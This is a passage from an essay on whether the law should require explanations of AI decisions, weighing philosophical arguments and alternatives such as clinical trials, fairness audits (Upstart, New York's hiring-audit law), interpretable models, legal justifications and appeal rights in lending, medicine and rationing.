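| Chan (2023) | Dignity and autonomy, because respecting patients includes being able to explain a diagnosis or treatment | It is unclear how much explanation respect requires |

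Lazar's argument applies even when the powerful use AI for the common good, so it doesn't depend on better outcomes. It fits a welfare office or a large online platform more easily than it fits one of many small lenders competing for the same customer.

The argument from respect is the best candidate for a duty to explain that would hold even if explanations changed nothing, including people's ability to plan. But respect rules out many of the explanations organisations might send. An invented reason is more insulting than a bank's admission that it doesn't know. People can also show respect without explaining anything, for instance by listening. Buijsman cites legal philosophers who think that defendants should have a chance to speak even when this isn't needed to reach the right verdict. If respect mainly requires a hearing, a bank could show it by letting the applicant talk to someone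 with the time and authority to reconsider.

### What justice requires of medical AI

Jocelyn Maclure used a similar argument in 2021 to defend a strict legal duty to explain AI decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. It relies on public reason, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which requires those who exercise power over others to justify their decisions with reasons that are publicly available and compatible with a shared idea of justice. In reply to the double-standard argument, Maclure accepts that individual people reason badly but argues that courts, appeals and reviews make up for this by producing public reasons. Maclure sees no equivalent for opaque AI and concludes that organisations must be able to explain their systems' decisions.

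Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that Maclure's demand for reasons could mean two things in medicine. The first is that people must know how the AI reached its output. But patients can consent to lithium without anyone knowing how it works, and Da Silva sees no reason why justice should require more of software. The second is that people must know why the health system allows the AI. Existing institutions can explain that without knowing how the AI reached its output. Before a hospital uses a new tool, the tool may have to pass an ethics review, clinical trials and a regulator's check of its safety and effectiveness. A public health service may also assess its costs and benefits before paying for it.

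Da Silva imagines a tool that has long worked well on varied groups of patients and in varied settings, and whose advice leads to better health than the average doctor's. If SHAP then gave a strange account of which inputs mattered, Da Silva would investigate further but keep the tool in use. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective would not have met this description, because although it predicted well, following its advice would have harmed asthmatics. But hospitals seldom have such good evidence about a tool. Da Silva admits that regulators' standards are often too low and that some tools escape review, and wants stronger evidence and regular audits. Da Silva also limits the defence to "at least" the lower-risk uses of AI.

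Da Silva's argument is persuasive when a patient can reject the AI's advice, but less so when the AI helps decide who goes without treatment. Suppose a hospital has ten dialysis machines and a model ranks a patient eleventh. Proof that the model is accurate explains why the hospital uses it, but not why ten other patients came first. Da Silva thinks opaque AI can satisfy a widely used standard for rationing, under which decisions must be public, rest on relevant reasons that people can be expected to accept, and be open to appeal. The hospital can publish its decision to use the model, but the patient can hardly appeal against the ranking on its merits if nobody knows what it was based on.

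### What the person making the decision needs

Arguments about rights may not persuade someone who cares only about results, so Buijsman, of TU Delft, tries to defend explanations by their results. Buijsman argues that patients and applicants are affected by the final decision, which usually depends on a person as well as a model. That person needs to know when to follow the model, and must later be able to account for the decision and correct mistakes. Buijsman thinks explanations are often necessary for both, so an accurate model without them may lead to worse results.

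There is good evidence that an AI's accuracy alone is not enough to ensure that people make good decisions with it. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time after seeing the output of an AI that was 86% accurate. They did not improve mainly because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the AI. Another experiment, in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates, found the opposite problem. Recruiters with an AI that was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate.

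People also respond only weakly to information about accuracy. In a third experiment, participants told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. This weakens the argument that publishing an accuracy figure can replace an explanation.

It is doubtful that the failure of accuracy shows a need for explanations. Buijsman concedes that showing people attributions or counterfactuals has made little or no difference in most experiments, and suggests that these methods don't produce real understanding. Explanations designed to make the AI's answers easier to check had better results in a few studies. In another study, people who saw a chatbot's answers without explanations kept relying on it after it became less accurate, and explanations seemed to reduce this risk. Buijsman also argues that people wouldn't bother to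 give each other reasons if it didn't help them make decisions. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a machine's explanations would help in the same way.

Buijsman therefore recommends keeping an opaque AI's output separate from the final decision, rather than banning such systems. Like Robbins, Buijsman thinks that what matters is whether someone can explain that decision. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests without indicating whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor can then use the test results to explain the diagnosis. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI examined the scans independently, and women went for further tests if either found something suspicious.

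A health insurer went further and let software pay straightforward claims automatically. An employee examined the rest without help from the AI and could explain any rejection. Buijsman thinks this respects the claimants' rights because nobody needs to challenge a payment. However, the employee's stated reasons could be the kind of after-the-fact story that Zerilli and colleagues describe. The employee also knows the software did not approve the claim, which may make a rejection more likely.

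The insurer's method works because paying one claim doesn't prevent it from paying another. But an employer may have only ten interviews to offer. If software fills eight of them automatically, it has already reduced everyone else's chances, and the recruiter who fills the last two can explain only part of why most applicants missed out.

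## What could the law require instead?

Few critics of mandatory explanation want to leave opaque systems unregulated. The main alternatives each serve some of the purposes that explanations are supposed to serve:

| Requirement | Purposes it serves | Purposes it leaves unserved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial before use, monitoring afterwards | Warranted trust | Contestation, recourse | Years of delay |
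| Independent audit | Finding errors and bias | Contestation, recourse | Experts' time |
| Interpretable models only | Recourse, contestation, finding errors | Showing that the rule itself is acceptable | Accuracy on some tasks |
| Legal justification | Contestation, respect | Finding hidden causes | Written policies and trained staff |
| Data correction and human review | Contestation, respect | Finding faults that affect many people | Reviewers' time |

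### Proof that the system works

A regulator could approve an AI system as it approves a medicine, on evidence that people do better with it. A Swedish trial of breast screening is an example of how to gather such evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other, software determined whether a scan needed one radiologist or two, and helped them spot suspicious areas.

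The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which screening doesn't find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a ratio of up to 1.20, and the whole interval is below that, but it includes 1, so the trial doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%.

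The trial established all of this without anyone needing to know why the software rated a particular scan as suspicious. But it can give an individual woman only odds. If she gets a clear result, her chance of developing an interval cancer is about 1.6 in 1,000. If the clinic recalls her, she has about a seven in ten chance of not having cancer. A biopsy can settle whether a recalled woman has cancer, so she doesn't need to contest the software's rating. A woman whose cancer the screening missed is in a worse position, because nothing prompts anyone to look again.

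An average result can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose the software missed every cancer in women with a condition that affects 1% of the population. The AI group would include about 530 of these women, and perhaps four of them would have cancer, too few to change the overall result noticeably.

Monitoring after approval can cover more people. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in ordinary screening. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling about the same number of women. The study was not randomised, so something other than AI may explain part of the difference. Still, monitoring on this scale would reveal a sudden fall in performance.

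The Swedish trial took nearly five years from the first woman's enrolment to the publication of its main result. Developers may replace a model several times in that period, and a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new trial.

Trials are harder to run in lending, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of them. If it approved 100 of 10,000 applicants whom its model would refuse, and 40 defaulted at a loss of £3,000 each, the test would cost £120,000, minus the interest from the other 60. The bank would learn that about 60% of the people it refuses would have repaid, but the remaining 9,900 applicants would still be refused without an explanation.

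### Audits with and without access

An auditor can look for faults that don't show up in an average. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) is the final report of an unusually open audit of Upstart, an American lending platform that uses data about applicants' education. In 2020 a campaign group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, concluded that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that serve mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but it reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model and data.

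The auditors found no evidence that any single input was a close stand-in for race or sex, though they couldn't rule out that combinations of inputs were. They also found that Upstart approved Black applicants less often than white applicants. They measured this gap as a ratio of approval rates, so if a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.84. The auditors looked for a fairer model whenever a statistically significant gap put the ratio below 0.90, and they found one that would probably have narrowed the gap and still met Upstart's business needs. A letter to a refused applicant could not have revealed these findings, since they concern how the model treats large numbers of people.

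Upstart adopted nearly all the auditors' recommendations but refused the most important one. Any figure for a model's accuracy is an estimate with a margin of error, and the auditors, Relman Colfax, wanted Upstart to adopt a fairer model if its accuracy fell within the current model's margin. Upstart replied that it should measure the difference between the two models directly. Upstart has a point about the statistics, because testing both models on the same applicants can reveal a small but real difference that the margin would hide. But developers tune the current model for accuracy, so a fairer one will usually be slightly less accurate. The auditors warned that if lenders insist on exactly equal accuracy, they may rarely or never adopt a fairer model. How much accuracy a lender must give up is a legal question that the auditors had no power to settle.

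New York City has the opposite problem, because it requires audits but sets few requirements for what they contain. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for these audits and found 116. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one that they could find. The rest did not necessarily break the law, since employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

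The audits compare groups by the same kind of ratio, and American regulators generally treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. But 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The share of ratios below 0.8 would be 28% if those applicants resembled the others, but could be 70% if they all belonged to one group. An employer may also rely on an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring, and some auditors tested tools on applicant scores they had generated at random.

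The law doesn't set a ratio that a tool must reach, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective".

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. Neither Upstart's agreement nor New York's law had an adequate trigger. A better law might require a lender with a ratio below 0.90 to adopt any fairer model that reduces accuracy by no more than a stated amount. It would also have to address the expense of audits, since Upstart's occupied three firms for more than three years.

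### Only interpretable models

Lawmakers could instead require interpretable models for certain decisions. *Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, dismisses post-hoc explanations as "guestimates", but its formal recommendations are more cautious. It says policymakers should "work to outline clear 'no-go' zones" for post-hoc explanations, based on the type of use and its impact. For high-impact uses, it says they should "consider the merits of" mandatory explainability standards and of mandatory audits and certification.

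In the paper's conclusion, Witzel and her colleagues go further and urge policymakers to call explicitly for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. They think post-hoc explanations should be a last resort, if tolerated at all, in law enforcement, finance and healthcare. But they don't draft a rule for any of these areas, and they leave out generative AI.

Witzel and two colleagues run PolyML, a company whose method their paper promotes. The method picks a few inputs, usually three to seven, before anyone builds a model, and any algorithm can then use them. A neural network with five inputs can still combine them in ways that nobody can follow, so Witzel and colleagues are only partly right that the resulting model is always interpretable. But a model with so few inputs is much easier to test. If each of five inputs has ten possible values, there are 100,000 combinations, and a bank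 could run every one and publish the results.

A law requiring interpretable models needs a definition of "interpretable" that companies can't stretch. One option is to count a model as interpretable if a person with the published model and their own data could work out the result by hand in ten minutes. A scorecard would pass, but Caruana's hospital readmission model, with its 4,000 curves and heat maps, would probably fail. The rule would suit lending better than diagnosis, because interpretable models often lose little accuracy on tabular data but much more on images and free text.

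Refused applicants could check such a model's calculations themselves, but this would not necessarily give them grounds for complaint. Witzel and colleagues illustrate an understandable model with a lender that approves anyone whose salary in thousands of dollars, minus their age, is more than 20. On a salary of $60,000, a 35-year-old passes and a 45-year-old fails. The 45-year-old can follow this rule, but to contest the refusal they would still need to argue that age should not count against them.

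### Reasons that answer to the law

Górski thinks a refused borrower mainly needs an argument that justifies the decision. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how people reach a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge may reach a decision partly by intuition, but people assess it by examining the facts, the legal provisions and the reasoning in the judgment, not the judge's brain activity. Górski wants a lender to provide the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and a chain of argument that the borrower and a supervisor can check.

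He compares a credit score to expert evidence. Polish courts rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but they cannot justify a judgment merely by saying that an expert decided the case. A bank likewise should not be able to justify a refusal by citing a score.

In a justification to the applicant who owes £12,000 on an income of £30,000, the bank might state that these debts are 40% of income and that its policy treats anything above 35% as high risk. It would also mention the two late payments on the credit register and explain why the law allows it to consider both facts. The applicant could dispute any of these statements, but could say little in reply to a SHAP value of −0.11. Górski cites studies in which lawyers were unfamiliar with technical explanations, such as passages of text highlighted by an AI, and found them hard to use. He has not tested whether borrowers do better with justifications.

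The main weakness of requiring a justification is that it can be legally adequate and still be false, like the respectable stories that Babic and Cohen warn about. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with a layer of logical rules to reduce errors, but using language models this way would make such stories easier to produce.

The gap between a judge's motives and stated reasons matters less, because a higher court can overturn a judgment that the stated reasons don't support. But a bank usually has no obligation to lend to anyone, so the law seldom determines whether it should have approved a loan.

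Lawmakers could narrow the gap by holding banks to their stated reasons. If an applicant disproved one, the bank would have to decide again without it. An auditor could also sample refusal letters, rerun the network with the stated factors changed, and look for applicants the bank approved despite the same debts and late payments. This would catch a bank that applies its 35% limit only in certain postcodes. The bank would need a written lending policy and staff who can compare decisions with it. If the network often contradicted the policy, the bank would have to change one of them.

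### Correcting records and reversing decisions

An applicant can prove that a record is wrong, or submit a new job contract, without knowing how the model works. EU law already gives many people some right to correct their data and ask for a review, but these rights are useful only if reviewers are willing to change decisions.

When people appeal decisions, reviewers often overturn them. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers large American health insurers that require approval before treatment. In 2025 the insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that serve mostly older people. They overturned 47% in Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million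 content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. Independent dispute bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025.

These figures don't show that most refusals are wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The insurance figures cover both human and automated decisions, and some refusals may have resulted from missing documents. In both systems people normally get some reason for the original decision, so the figures also don't show how well they could appeal without one.

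According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of refusals that year and won at least partly in 80.7% of those appeals. Appeals therefore changed about 9% of all refusals. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and the US health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to check their refusals more carefully. The other two programmes lack this step and have lower reversal rates, but they also differ in other ways.

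Human review works less well when it is a routine part of the original decision. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran an experiment with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose between pairs of applicants. Some had advice from an AI that used the applicants' gender and nationality, and others from one that ignored both. Participants knew which AI they had and saw how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, but they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. In follow-up sessions, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough, and recommends continuous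 monitoring of the results and guidance on when to override an AI.

Counting how often people override an AI would not show whether they were right to do so. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes an experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates were not significantly different from those of judges without the tool. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked debt cases with an AI's help tended to rely too much on its wrong recommendations, though the effect was small.

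An appeal may work better than routine oversight because the applicant gives the reviewer a specific reason to doubt the decision. It can also bring up cases that no person would otherwise have seen. *Beyond accuracy* points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If a bank sends only borderline scores to its loan officers, they won't see a mistake that the model made with high confidence unless the applicant appeals.

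The law would have to specify who reviews decisions. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that the AI Act requires a competent person with authority but that nobody says who this is. For a refused loan, the reviewer could be someone who did not make the original decision and has the power to reverse it. If a bank refused 10,000 people and 11.5% appealed, it would have 1,150 cases to review, which would cost £46,000 at £40 each.

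### Would individuals have anything to argue from?

Supporters of a right to explanation can object that these alternatives help regulators and the public, while a wrongly refused applicant learns only that the model passed its tests. This is true of trials and audits on their own, and a bank could even cite a good audit against the applicant as evidence that its model is reliable. The objection does not apply to interpretable models, because the applicant can redo the calculation. A right to review only partly answers it, because an applicant who receives no reasons has to guess which of a hundred entries to dispute.

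For loans, the law could answer most of the objection by combining several requirements. The bank would send a refused applicant a letter giving its principal reasons, along with a copy of their data, and a reviewer could reverse the refusal. An auditor would check a sample of the letters against the model. Applicants would not need to understand the network or take the bank's word for its reasons. The bank would not have to explain the model's calculations, but it would still have to give reasons, so this approach would not satisfy Karlan and Kugelberg, who reject a general right to an explanation.

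Audits could also give individuals an argument they could never have put together themselves. If an audit found that a bank refused Black applicants more often than equally creditworthy white ones, the law could make the bank reopen its refusals of Black applicants and prove that each was sound. Reopening individual refusals was not one of the three agreed goals of the Upstart audit.

In breast screening, the law could give women the right to a second reading by a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's result. A woman who was still worried after a clear result could then ask for one. If one woman in 20 asked, the extra readings would add back only about 6% of the work that the AI saved in the Swedish trial.

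Rationing is harder, because no later test can show that a hospital ranked a patient wrongly for a dialysis machine, and moving one patient up moves another down. The best combination is probably an interpretable model with published criteria and a review before treatment starts. If there are ten machines, the patient ranked eleventh could check their points and dispute a wrong entry, and the patient ranked tenth could do the same before losing their place.
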